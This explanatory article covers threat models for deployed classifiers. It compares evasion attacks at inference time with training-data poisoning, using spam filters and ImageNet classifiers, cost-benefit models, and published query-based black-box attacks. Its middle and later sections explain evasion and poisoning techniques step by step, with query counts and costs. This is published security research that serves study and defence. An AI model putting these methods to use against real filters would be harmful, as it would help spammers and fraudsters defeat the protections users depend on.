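# Why threat models for deployed classifiers assume attacks at inference time rather than on training data

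## What can be attacked, and when

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Engineers build most modern classifiers by machine learning, fitting a model to labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand. A classifier is deployed once it sorts new inputs in a working product, and people who lose out from its decisions then have a reason to attack it. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at inference time, when the trained model classifies new inputs, so that the model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data or its labels so that training produces a faulty model.

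Most threat models for deployed classifiers assume evasion, which *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) calls the most common type of attack. They usually set poisoning aside because outsiders can rarely reach training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) argues in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. How far that holds for a given product depends on who can access which parts of the system, and at which stage. A mail filter is a good test case because strangers write most of what it learns from.

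### One mail filter, from collection to retraining

Suppose a mail provider collects messages sent to its users to train a spam filter. Anyone can email those users, so a spammer can add text to the pool of possible training data without breaking into the provider's systems. But the spammer cannot see the rest of the pool or know which messages the provider will keep.

Each message then needs a label, which may come from the provider's staff, older filtering rules, or users who press a "report spam" button. A spammer with a few hundred accounts can also use that button. If only staff assign labels, the spammer controls the text but not the label. Researchers call poisoning under that restriction clean-label poisoning. NIST gives malware detection as the typical setting, where anyone can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another external method supply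 the labels.

Training runs on the provider's own machines, where an outsider has the least access. To interfere, an attacker would have to tamper with the training code, a third-party library, or the pretrained model the provider starts from. That requires a break-in or a compromised supplier.

At deployment, the provider installs the finished model and keeps its parameters (the numbers set during training) fixed. The spammer can now reword a message until it gets through, and can open an account with the same provider to see which folder each attempt lands in.

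Spam changes, so email providers retrain their filters on recent mail. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that an attacker can try to steer this retraining, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice. They illustrated the attack on a deliberately naive anomaly detector, which draws a sphere of fixed size around the average of past data, accepts any new point that falls inside, and retrains on the points it has accepted. An attacker with no access to a database can repeatedly place points on the edge of the sphere nearest a forbidden input, which drags the centre in that direction until the sphere covers the input.

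Retraining blurs the distinction between attacks at inference time and attacks on training data, because a message that reaches a spam filter on Monday may be a training example by Friday. NIST reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails in several large efforts to poison Gmail's spam classifier, so that later malicious mail would pass. It classes these efforts as poisoning, even though the filter was already in service, because the attackers were counting on its continuous updates.

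An attacker's options also depend on how widely the provider shares one model. Barreno and colleagues contrast filters that learn from a single user's mail with filters that learn from many users. A personal filter has little data and is unprepared for each new kind of spam, but a spammer cannot easily study it. A shared filter adapts faster, but anyone who can get a copy can test messages against it before sending them to everybody else.

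### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. According to Machado and colleagues, it also sets the conditions under which a defence is supposed to give its guarantees. For example, an engineer who hardens a filter against reworded messages has not guaranteed that it will withstand mislabelled training messages.

NIST sorts attackers' goals by the kind of damage they cause. An integrity violation makes the classifier give the answer the attacker wants, such as labeling spam as legitimate. An availability breakdown makes the service useless, for instance by sending so much legitimate mail to the spam folder that users switch the filter off. A privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model. Attacks can also be broad or targeted. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson,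 Barreno and colleagues, describes two poisoning attacks on the SpamBayes filter. One ruined it for all mail, and the other stopped a victim from receiving particular messages.

NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control of the training data, the model, the inputs at inference time and the source code, as well as query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. The list also includes a restriction, the "label limit", which applies to attackers who cannot choose the labels of the points they insert. Evasion needs control of the input, plus query access if the attacker does not know the model. Ordinary data poisoning needs some control of the training data. A backdoor needs both kinds of control, because the attacker plants a trigger in the training set, such as an odd phrase that appears only in messages labelled legitimate, and later puts the same phrase into the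 spam that has to get through.

Attackers with "access to the training data" can often read it or alter it, but not both. A spammer whose messages end up in the training pool can add to the data without being able to read it, while somebody who downloads a public collection of emails used to train a vendor's filter can read the data but not change it. The case for ignoring poisoning depends on attackers being unable to alter the data. Being able to read it matters mostly for evasion, because it helps them build a stand-in for the model.

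### The two problems written out

Let f be the trained classifier, x an input and y its correct class. Let Δ(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. Evasion is the search for

x′ in Δ(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y.

For images, researchers usually write x′ = x + δ and limit the size of the change, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. They can measure size with the L0 norm, which counts the altered pixels, the L2 norm, which is straight-line distance, or the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. In a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x′) = t for a class t that the attacker has picked. With only two classes, such as spam and legitimate, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest, and step along it.

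Mail has no natural limit ε on the size of an attacker's changes. A spammer may add words, misspell them or move the text into a picture, but the link must still work and the reader must still understand the offer. NIST stresses that methods from the image literature do not carry over directly to security applications, because they produce inputs that could not be working programs or valid network traffic.

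Nothing in the evasion problem changes f. In poisoning, f is the thing that moves. Write D for the clean training data, P for the attacker's points, θ for the parameters and ℓ for the loss, the penalty that training tries to make small. The attacker wants to

choose P to maximise A(θ*(P)),

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ P.

A measures the attacker's success, which could be the error rate on all mail or the chance that one chosen message gets through. In practice, P is also limited in size, and under clean-label rules the attacker chooses each input x in P but someone else assigns its label y.

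Choosing P is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that it contains another minimisation, which here is the provider's whole training run. To score a single candidate P exactly, the attacker would have to train the model on it. To improve P, the attacker needs to know how the trained parameters change when one poisoned point moves. Both steps require a decent guess at D, the training algorithm, and any cleaning the provider does beforehand. Optimised poisoning may therefore require white-box access to both the model and the training data, as NIST notes.

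Some poisoning methods are easier. In label flipping, the attacker inserts examples with wrong labels and skips the inner problem, though degrading the whole model this way may take a large share of the training set. The attacker can also solve the problem on their own model and hope that the poison works on the real one. Poisoning is still harder to compute than an attack at inference time, but that doesn't make it a worse choice for the attacker, since one poisoned model can keep misclassifying messages.

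### Degrees of access

Authors describe what the attacker knows with a scale of "boxes". The table gives the common meanings.

| Access | Parameters | Training data | Queries | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Usually yes | As many as the attacker likes, on a private copy | Everything the model computes |
| Grey-box | Some details, such as the architecture without the parameters | Sometimes, or similar data | Varies | Varies |
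| Black-box | No | Disputed | Yes, within a query budget | Scores, or labels only |
| No-box | No | No; only a few examples of the same kind | None | None |

A query budget is the number of inputs that an attacker can submit before the operator stops them or they run out of money. A score output includes the model's confidence in one or more classes, while a label-only output gives only the chosen class. A spammer who checks which folder a test message landed in has label-only access. Labels alone give an attacker less information than scores, but attack methods exist for both.

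Sources disagree about whether a black-box attacker has access to the training data. NIST assumes the attacker knows nothing about it, as do *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) and *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020). Machado and colleagues also start from a strict definition, in which the attacker has no information about the model at all. But in the score-based and transfer-based attacks they recommend for black-box settings, the attacker uses the target's own training dataset. Experimenters have often made the same choice, and Li and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier studies that trained the attacker's model on the same data as the victim's. Success rates from such studies can't be assumed to hold for a spammer who has never seen the provider's mail.

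Definitions of the other box terms also differ. For Machado and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence around it, whereas NIST uses the term for anything between black-box and white-box. An attacker who knows the architecture and parameters but has never seen the training data is therefore grey-box under NIST's definition. The same attacker could count as white-box under Machado and colleagues' definition, which requires only knowledge of the architecture and parameters of the model and of any defence.

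The no-box setting restricts the attacker most. Li and colleagues give the attacker no model details, training set or queries, only a small number of examples (tens at most) from the same problem domain. A spammer nearly always has that many. Barreno and colleagues had already doubted that keeping the training set secret helps an operator much, because anyone who understands the problem knows part of what the set contains.

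An attacker with little access to the target model can partly compensate by training or downloading a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. They craft inputs to fool the surrogate, whose parameters they know, and send those inputs to the target. If an input that fools the surrogate also fools the target, the attack has transferred. NIST attributes transfer partly to different models learning overlapping boundaries between classes.

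This technique is older than the current terms for it and started with email. Barreno and colleagues cite a 2004 talk in which John Graham-Cumming described training a second statistical spam filter on feedback from the filter under attack, then using the second filter to find words that made spam undetectable by the original.

### From exploratory and causative to NIST's stages

The division between attacks on inputs and attacks on training goes back to Barreno and colleagues, who used a network intrusion detector as their running example. They classified attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences training, how narrowly the attack is targeted, and whether it violates integrity or availability. On the first axis, they called attacks that alter training by influencing the training data causative, and those that leave training unchanged exploratory.

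Causative attacks correspond closely to what people now call data poisoning. Exploratory attacks correspond less closely to evasion. The 2006 definition covers probing the learner or analysing it offline to discover information, and one use of that information is to find an intrusion that the detector lets through. Later authors narrowed the term. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) describes exploratory attacks as exploitation of the classifier. Machado and colleagues treat "evasive or exploratory attacks" as one class that occurs at inference time and can also involve gathering information.

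NIST now classifies attacks first by stage of learning, training or deployment, and then by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. Much of what was called exploratory in 2006 now falls under either integrity or privacy. Evasion is an integrity violation. Attacks that extract the model, or that reveal whether a given record was in the training set, fall under privacy, even though a stolen model may be used mainly to prepare an evasion.

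The category of training-time attacks has expanded since Barreno and colleagues defined causative attacks by influence over training data alone. NIST also includes model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the parameters directly, and attacks through the source code. Even if the mail provider secured its training set, a malicious supplier could still attack the classifier. Securing the training set is also hard to reconcile with retraining on mail that strangers send.

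## Theory: what an attack costs and what it gains

A spammer who attacks a mail filter for money needs the expected gain to exceed the cost. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q and is worth G when it does. It pays if

q·G > C_access + C_craft + C_wait + d·L.

The three C terms are the costs of getting into a position to attack, making the malicious inputs or training examples, and waiting for a result. The last term is the chance of detection, d, times the loss that follows, L.

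Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) state a version of this rule for evasion in *Adversarial Classification*. A spammer can turn a message x into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), the sum of the costs of changing individual features, such as the presence of a word. Getting the message delivered instead of blocked is worth ΔU. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost x′ that the filter passes, and sends it only if W(x, x′) < ΔU. The cost is partly lost persuasion, since a heavily disguised advertisement stops selling the product. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the filter completely, so their model has no terms for access or waiting.

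*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) interprets L, the attacker's loss from detection, as an opportunity cost, namely the value of future attacks that the attacker can no longer make. L is tiny for a spammer with a throwaway account.

An attacker with thousands of targets also has to cover the cost of the failed attempts. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may open an occasional account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. A laboratory demonstration of poisoning therefore shows that the probability of success can be high under the conditions of the experiment, but that is not enough to make poisoning profitable on average.

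### Evasion against poisoning

Evasion is the easier attack in almost every product because attackers can reach the classifier's inputs more easily than its training data. A spammer can send messages to a mail filter for free. Getting those messages into the training set with labels that help the spammer is easy if the filter retrains on incoming mail, but very hard if it learned from a fixed collection labelled by staff.

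Evasion also gives faster feedback. The spammer can check a test account within minutes, whereas a poisoner has to wait for the next training run and may never learn whether the provider kept the poisoned messages. But poisoning can last longer. If the provider retrains every quarter, a disguise found today may stop working within three months, while poisoned examples added today may do nothing for three months but can then work for as long as they stay in the training set.

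A spammer loses almost nothing when a message is blocked, but a poisoner loses the whole investment if the provider discovers the poisoned data and returns to an earlier version of the training set. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that the fixed cost of developing exploits for ordinary software vulnerabilities would make attackers delay, and that mass attackers would mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit. Data on observed mass attacks supported both predictions. Poisoning also requires a large outlay before any return, so these findings suggest, though only by analogy, that attackers would tend to avoid it.

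What poisoning offers in exchange is scale. Consider a spammer with n messages to deliver, who can get each one past the filter by evasion at a cost of e. Poisoning costs F in total, succeeds with probability q, and then lets all n messages through unaltered. If it fails, the spammer goes back to evasion. Poisoning thus saves n·e with probability q, and it is the better choice only if

F < q·n·e.

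As an invented example, if an attacker has ten million messages to send, evasion costs a hundredth of a cent per message, and poisoning has an even chance of working, then poisoning is worth at most $500, half the $1,000 that evasion would cost. Cheap evasion therefore limits what an attacker would pay to poison the training data. If better defences raised the cost of evasion a hundredfold, the limit would rise to $50,000.

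Evasion can't achieve some attackers' goals. For example, a company that wants a competitor's mail to land in the spam folder can't do that by disguising its own messages, so the ease of evasion is no reason for it to avoid poisoning the training data.

### The Raff, Benaroch and Farris grid

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should not pay for a robust model, meaning one that an attacker cannot easily subvert. Robust training can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it usually produces a model that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

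They measure risk exposure as an attack's probability multiplied by its cost. They rate nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge. In the table, p is the probability they assign. Inversion means extracting information about the model or its training data.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (p ≈ 0) | Unrealistic (p ≈ 0) | Impractical (p ≈ 0) |
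| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable (p low) | Solvable (p low) | Impractical (p ≈ 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (p low) | Realistic (p medium) | Impractical (p ≈ 0) |

A "realistic" attack has a reasonable expectation of success and a measurable effect. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the operator has been negligent, and an "impractical" one requires so much information that the attacker would need unreasonable resources. A "solvable" attack is one the operator can counter well without a robust model, for example with differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual records.

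White-box evasion gets the same rating as white-box poisoning. Raff and colleagues reason that people with that much access usually have an easier way to do harm. Someone who can alter a hospital's scans undetected could more easily alter the patient's record, and malware authors can hide a file's contents with standard "packing" tools instead of computing an adversarial input. The grid therefore supports assuming evasion by outsiders who know only part of the system, which is a narrower assumption than "evasion, not poisoning." Raff and colleagues make exceptions for companies that have already lost data in a break-in and for models shipped to users who can take the software apart.

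They cite an evaluation in which poisoning often failed even under conditions that favoured the attacker. They also argue that operators can check who labels the data, sign each example together with its label, and restore an older version of the data after an attack. They expect an attacker who has to change a lot of data to find a better use for the effort.

### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

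Behind the grid is a small cost model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the operator gives up by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an adversarial one costs c_a. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model misclassifies attacks only as often as it misclassifies anything else. Both assumptions flatter robustness. Leaving training costs aside, the operator breaks even when

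c_n(1−p)(1−A) + c_a·p = c_n(1−p)(1−A+z) + c_a·p(1−A+z).

The left side is the expected cost per input with the ordinary model, and the right side is the same cost with the robust one. Cancelling the terms they share and collecting everything that contains z gives

p·c_a·A = z·[p·c_a + (1−p)·c_n],

and so

z = p·c_a·A / (p·c_a + (1−p)·c_n).

Robustness saves money if it reduces accuracy by less than this. Raff and colleagues next give the simplified equation p·c_a·z + c_n = p(c_a·A + c_n·z), which appears to be missing a factor of z after the first c_n. Their 2023 preprint has the same equation. This doesn't affect their argument, because their next result, z = p·A when the two kinds of error cost the same, follows from the corrected equation.

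Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. With equal costs, z = 0.0095, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Raff and colleagues give this example, and it supports their advice because losing even one percentage point of accuracy is too much.

Suppose an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one. Then z = 0.95/1.99, or about 0.48, and the operator should accept a robust model that is barely 47% accurate, which is worse than random guessing in a two-class problem. Nobody would run such a filter, but the recommendation has reversed. Leaving aside training costs, robust training that lowered accuracy by five percentage points would be worthwhile once an adversarial error cost 5.5 times as much as an ordinary one.

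The next table gives the tolerable loss, in percentage points, for other values, again with A = 0.95.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | c_a = c_n | c_a = 10·c_n | c_a = 100·c_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

Raff and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume an attack costs the same as an ordinary error. When a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest customer may return the money or a court may recover it, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. They accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude and that robust models may then be viable. Their general recommendation therefore depends on most companies facing few attacks or attacks that cost them little.

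They also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their first equation implies the opposite, because z grows with A. An attack that always succeeds causes a larger drop in accuracy when the model is otherwise nearly always right.

The extra cost of robust training, D_R, makes robustness harder to justify. If every error costs the same amount, c, Raff and colleagues find that the operator breaks even at c = D_R/(p·A − z). (Their printed equation has a minus sign where the first equation requires a plus, but the result is right.) The other terms are costs per input, so D_R must be the extra training bill divided by the number of inputs the model will classify. In the example with 1% attacks, a robust model that gave up half a percentage point of accuracy would be worth building only if each error cost at least 222 times D_R. Unlike a small company, a busy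 mail service can spread the training bill over billions of messages.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The near-zero probability of poisoning is a judgement. Raff and colleagues say the values in their grid are "inferred by the scenario and our judgment". They rate the cost of a successful poisoning attack as large, so the low exposure comes entirely from the low probability, p. How close p is to zero therefore matters a great deal, since a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million is the same exposure as a 1% chance of losing $100,000. They also say the values describe a generic or average company, and a mail provider that retrains on strangers' messages is not average in its risk of poisoning.

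The break-even formula also doesn't justify the poisoning row. In the formula, p is the share of inputs at inference time that are attacks, and each attack causes at most one error. A poisoner attacks once, before any of those inputs arrive, and may cause thousands of errors. Poisoning that ruined a filter for all mail would also lower A. Raff and colleagues don't model either effect.

The formula also treats p as fixed, though attackers respond to what operators do. Dalvi and colleagues therefore model the problem as a game in which the classifier starts out assuming clean data, the adversary finds the best response, the classifier adapts, and so on. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, analysed a game that includes economic factors on both sides and the accuracy lost by defending. They concluded that the most influential factor in practice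 might be the maximum amount of adversarial examples, which corresponds to an upper limit on p.

If an undefended filter attracts attackers and their share of its inputs rises from 1% to 10%, the tolerable accuracy loss with equal costs rises from 0.95 to 9.5 points. An operator who skipped robustness because attacks were rare would then have made the wrong choice. A successful defence against evasion also raises e in the earlier comparison, and with it the amount a spammer would pay to poison the filter. Poisoning may be rare partly because evasion is so cheap. If so, it would become more common once evasion became hard. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to become attackers' easiest option eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they recommend long-term plans for robustness.

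### The price of a cheap disguise, in queries

Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer full knowledge of the filter. Without it, the spammer has to experiment, and the crafting cost depends on how many queries that takes. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, were able to put bounds on the number. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier flags and one that it passes, may submit any combination of features, and sees only labels. The cost of an input x is its weighted distance from the attacker's ideal input xᵃ, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch:

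a(x) = Σ aᵢ·|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|.

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among inputs the classifier passes. Lowd and Meek asked whether an attacker can get within a given factor of that minimum using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features and the length of the problem's description.

They proved that this is possible for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and flag an input if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum for any ε above zero. The attacker first changes the flagged input into the passed input, one feature at a time. The change that flips the label reveals a feature with nonzero weight. The attacker then moves each of the other features until the label flips again, which gives an estimate of their relative weights.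 Finally, the attacker changes only the feature of xᵃ with the most weight per unit of cost.

Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder to handle. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a particular feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can get within a factor of two of the minimum number of changes without a full copy of the classifier. The method starts from a legitimate message and treats every difference from the ideal spam as a change. It then undoes single changes, or replaces two changes with one, as long as the resulting message still gets through the filter, and stops when no such step remains.

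To see how many queries "polynomial" meant in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each one 1,000 times with each of three word lists. Successful attacks typically altered between 10 and 34 words, and the worst altered 1.5 times as many as necessary. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 for one filter with a list of 1,000 random words to 261,000 for the other with a 23,000-word dictionary. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack never found a starting feature. Even 9,000 test messages is a lot for one mail account, although Lowd and Meek say domain knowledge can reduce the number significantly.

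*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and the spherical anomaly detector that Barreno and colleagues used to illustrate poisoning.

Suppose the flagged class is convex and the attacker's cost is the weighted sum above. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped region around xᵃ, with two corners for each of the D features. If the classifier flags all 2D corners, then by convexity it flags the whole region, so no evading input costs C or less. If it doesn't flag a corner, that corner is an evading input at cost C. The attacker can therefore use binary search on C to approximate the minimum cost. With 1,000 features, initial cost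 bounds that differ by a factor of 1,000, and a target within 10% of the minimum, the simplest version of the search needs seven rounds and at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that every method needs at least D queries in the worst case.

Their other results are less favourable to the attacker. If the passed class is the convex one, their randomised search needs a number of queries that grows roughly as D⁵. This is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it is on the order of 10¹⁵, more than any deployed classifier would answer. If the flagged class is convex and the attacker measures cost as straight-line distance, the number of queries grows exponentially with D. Even with only 20 features, getting within 10% of the minimum cost can take about seven million queries. That result protects only against attacks whose cost is close to the minimum. An attacker who will accept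 more than √D times the minimum, about 4.5 times for 20 features, can use the corner search, which needs few queries. Under Dalvi and colleagues' rule, any disguise that costs less than ΔU is good enough.

Nelson and colleagues assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Their attacker knows the classifier's features and can query any point in the feature space, whereas a real spammer has to write an email that produces the desired features. They also don't require the attacker to be covert, and they note that starting every query from the desired attack makes the attacker's purpose easier to infer. Neither paper covers deep neural networks, whose classes need not be convex.

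Because the classifier is fixed, Nelson and colleagues call the training data "irrelevant" to the attack. Lowd and Meek wondered whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained, and Nelson and colleagues left open whether their search could work against a learner that adapts to the queries. An attacker facing such a learner would learn less from each query, but would also be supplying its training data.

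## Laboratory attacks that query the classifier

An attacker who can query a classifier doesn't need its parameters or training data to attack it. Lowd and Meek proved this for linear spam filters, and later researchers demonstrated it on deep neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Most of the work in such an attack is querying the classifier, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on what the classifier returns.

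### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose a classifier returns its confidence F(x) that image x belongs to the class the attacker wants. Someone with the parameters can compute the gradient of F and follow it. Someone without them can measure it one colour value at a time, by raising the value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two scores:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·vᵢ) − F(x − h·vᵢ)] / 2h.

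Here h is a small number, and vᵢ is a vector that changes only the i-th value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so estimating a single gradient takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. An attack usually needs many gradients.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. They drew a random vector δ and submitted both x + σδ and x − σδ for a small σ, which shows whether F rises or falls along δ and how steeply. Combining n such queries gives the estimate

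g = (1/σn) · Σ F(x + σδᵢ)·δᵢ.

The estimate g leans towards directions that raise F and away from those that lower it. Ilyas and colleagues used n = 50, so g is computed from only 25 pairs of opposite directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. This makes g a poor approximation of the gradient, but the attacker only needs a direction in which F tends to rise. After each estimate, the attack moves every colour value one small step up or down according to the sign of g, and trims any change larger than the limit ε.

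Their images were 299 pixels wide, so measuring one gradient value by value would have taken 536,406 queries. The median attack with random directions took about 11,600 queries in total, enough for roughly 230 steps. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) then argued that the best estimators of this kind were already optimal in a natural sense, and used prior information about the gradient to reduce the number of queries further.

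Some score-based attacks don't estimate a gradient. The Square attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels by the maximum allowed amount, keeps a change if it moves the scores toward the attacker's goal, and uses smaller squares as it goes on. In a comparison in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), it succeeded on every image, with an average of 2,317 queries.

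### The cost of hiding the scores

Few products return every score, so Ilyas and colleagues defined three more realistic settings. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the scores but can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the classifier returns scores only for its top few classes. In the label-only setting, it returns the top few labels in order, without scores. For the second and third settings, they tested the hardest case, in which the attacker sees only the top class.

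The target was a classifier trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack had to make the classifier assign a photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class without changing any colour value by more than 5% of its range. Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 photographs, or 100 for the label-only attack. They quote the price of a commercial nudity detector as at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. The last column applies that price to their median query counts.

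| Setting | Attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | All scores | 99.2% | About 11,600 | $22 |
| Partial-information | Top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Label-only | Top class | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

The partial-information attack starts from an image of the class the attacker wants, because the classifier may not return that class for the original photograph. To make a photograph of skiers register as a dog, the attacker starts with a picture of a dog and gradually blends in the skiers, adjusting the image so that "dog" stays among the classes returned.

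The label-only attack works the same way but uses a substitute for the missing score. It submits 50 randomly altered copies of the current image and counts how many are still labeled "dog". This count can replace the score because altered copies tend to lose the label more often as the image gets closer to the edge of the dog class. Each substitute score takes 50 queries, which accounts for nearly all of the 54-fold difference between the last two medians.

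At these prices, the rule from the theory section gives very different values for poisoning depending on what the classifier returns. For an attacker with 1,000 images to disguise and an even chance that poisoning would work, it would be worth at most $11,000 if the classifier returned all its scores, but over $3 million if it returned only labels. Hiding the scores therefore makes the training data a more attractive target, but only as long as label-only attacks stay this expensive.

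Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with confidence scores that were not probabilities. They doubled the limit on changes to 10% and made an image that looks like skiers but that the service labelled "dog". They present this one image as a demonstration and give no success rate.

Rounding the scores is a milder restriction than removing them. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. They offer this as background, not as an experimental result, and "easily" is probably too strong. The random probes that Ilyas and colleagues used typically changed a colour value by about a thousandth of its range, which might not change a score rounded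 to two decimal places. But an attacker can use larger probes and accept a cruder estimate. If the defender adds fresh random noise to each score, the attacker can average over repeated queries, although halving the noise takes four times as many. At worst, the attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack, so rounding or adding noise can't hinder the attacker more than removing the scores would.

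### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another. Far from the boundary, nearby queries all return the same label, so the attacker can't tell which way to change the input. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that label-only attacks must therefore search close to the boundary.

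Most of these attacks follow the same plan. The attacker starts with a forbidden image x and another image that the classifier passes. They submit the image halfway between the two, and the classifier's response shows which half of the line connecting the images contains the decision boundary. Repeating this ten times locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length. This gives an altered image that passes but may look nothing like x. The attacker then tries slightly different directions from x, looks for one in which the boundary is closer, and measures the distance again. Over many rounds, the change to x shrinks until people either don't notice it or don't mind it.

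The attacks differ mainly in how they choose the next direction. The Boundary attack tries small random changes and keeps those that help. HopSkipJump tests many random changes around a point on the boundary, gives each a value of +1 or −1 according to the label, and averages them into a rough gradient. RayS tries only directions that push every colour value up or down by the same amount, and flips the signs in one rectangular region at a time.

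The original Boundary attack needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that fool a classifier, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). Later attacks reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several of these attacks against one ImageNet classifier, counting any wrong class as a success. The Boundary attack took 4,555 queries to bring the median straight-line distance between the original and altered images down to 10, and HopSkipJump took 1,752. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, a distance of 10 equals shifting every colour value by about 6.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. RayS needed 328 queries to bring the largest change to any colour value down to 8 on the same scale.

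If the attack took 328 queries, it would fit within the nudity detector's first 2,500, and poisoning would no longer be cheaper. Targeted attacks are harder. In the targeted setting Suya and colleagues examined, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that could see all the scores succeeded almost every time. For a filter with only two classes, there is no difference between targeted and untargeted attacks.

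Recent attacks aim to extract more information from each label. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses gradients from surrogate models as a first guess and corrects them by testing random directions on the target. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the sign of the gradient, and *GuidedRay* (2026) searches for better directions in targeted attacks. Attackers who see only labels remain at a disadvantage to those who see scores. Lee and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries.

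### Problems with the comparisons

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare because the attackers start with different resources. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four properties:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- whether each query returns a label, the top few scores or all the scores;
- whether the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all;
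- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Many combinations had no published attacks. One gap is attacks by someone with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's training data, which Suya and colleagues consider perhaps the most realistic case. Another is attacks on classifiers that return only their top few scores. Commercial services often work this way, but only Ilyas and colleagues had explicitly designed an attack for this case.

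Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to this setting, and their version clearly outperformed the attack by Ilyas and colleagues. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the predicted label, mostly did better than their version. Seeing the top score can't make an attacker worse off, since the attacker can ignore it, so this result reflects how little work has gone into attacks that use the score. Measured differences between settings therefore partly reflect how much researchers have worked on each one.

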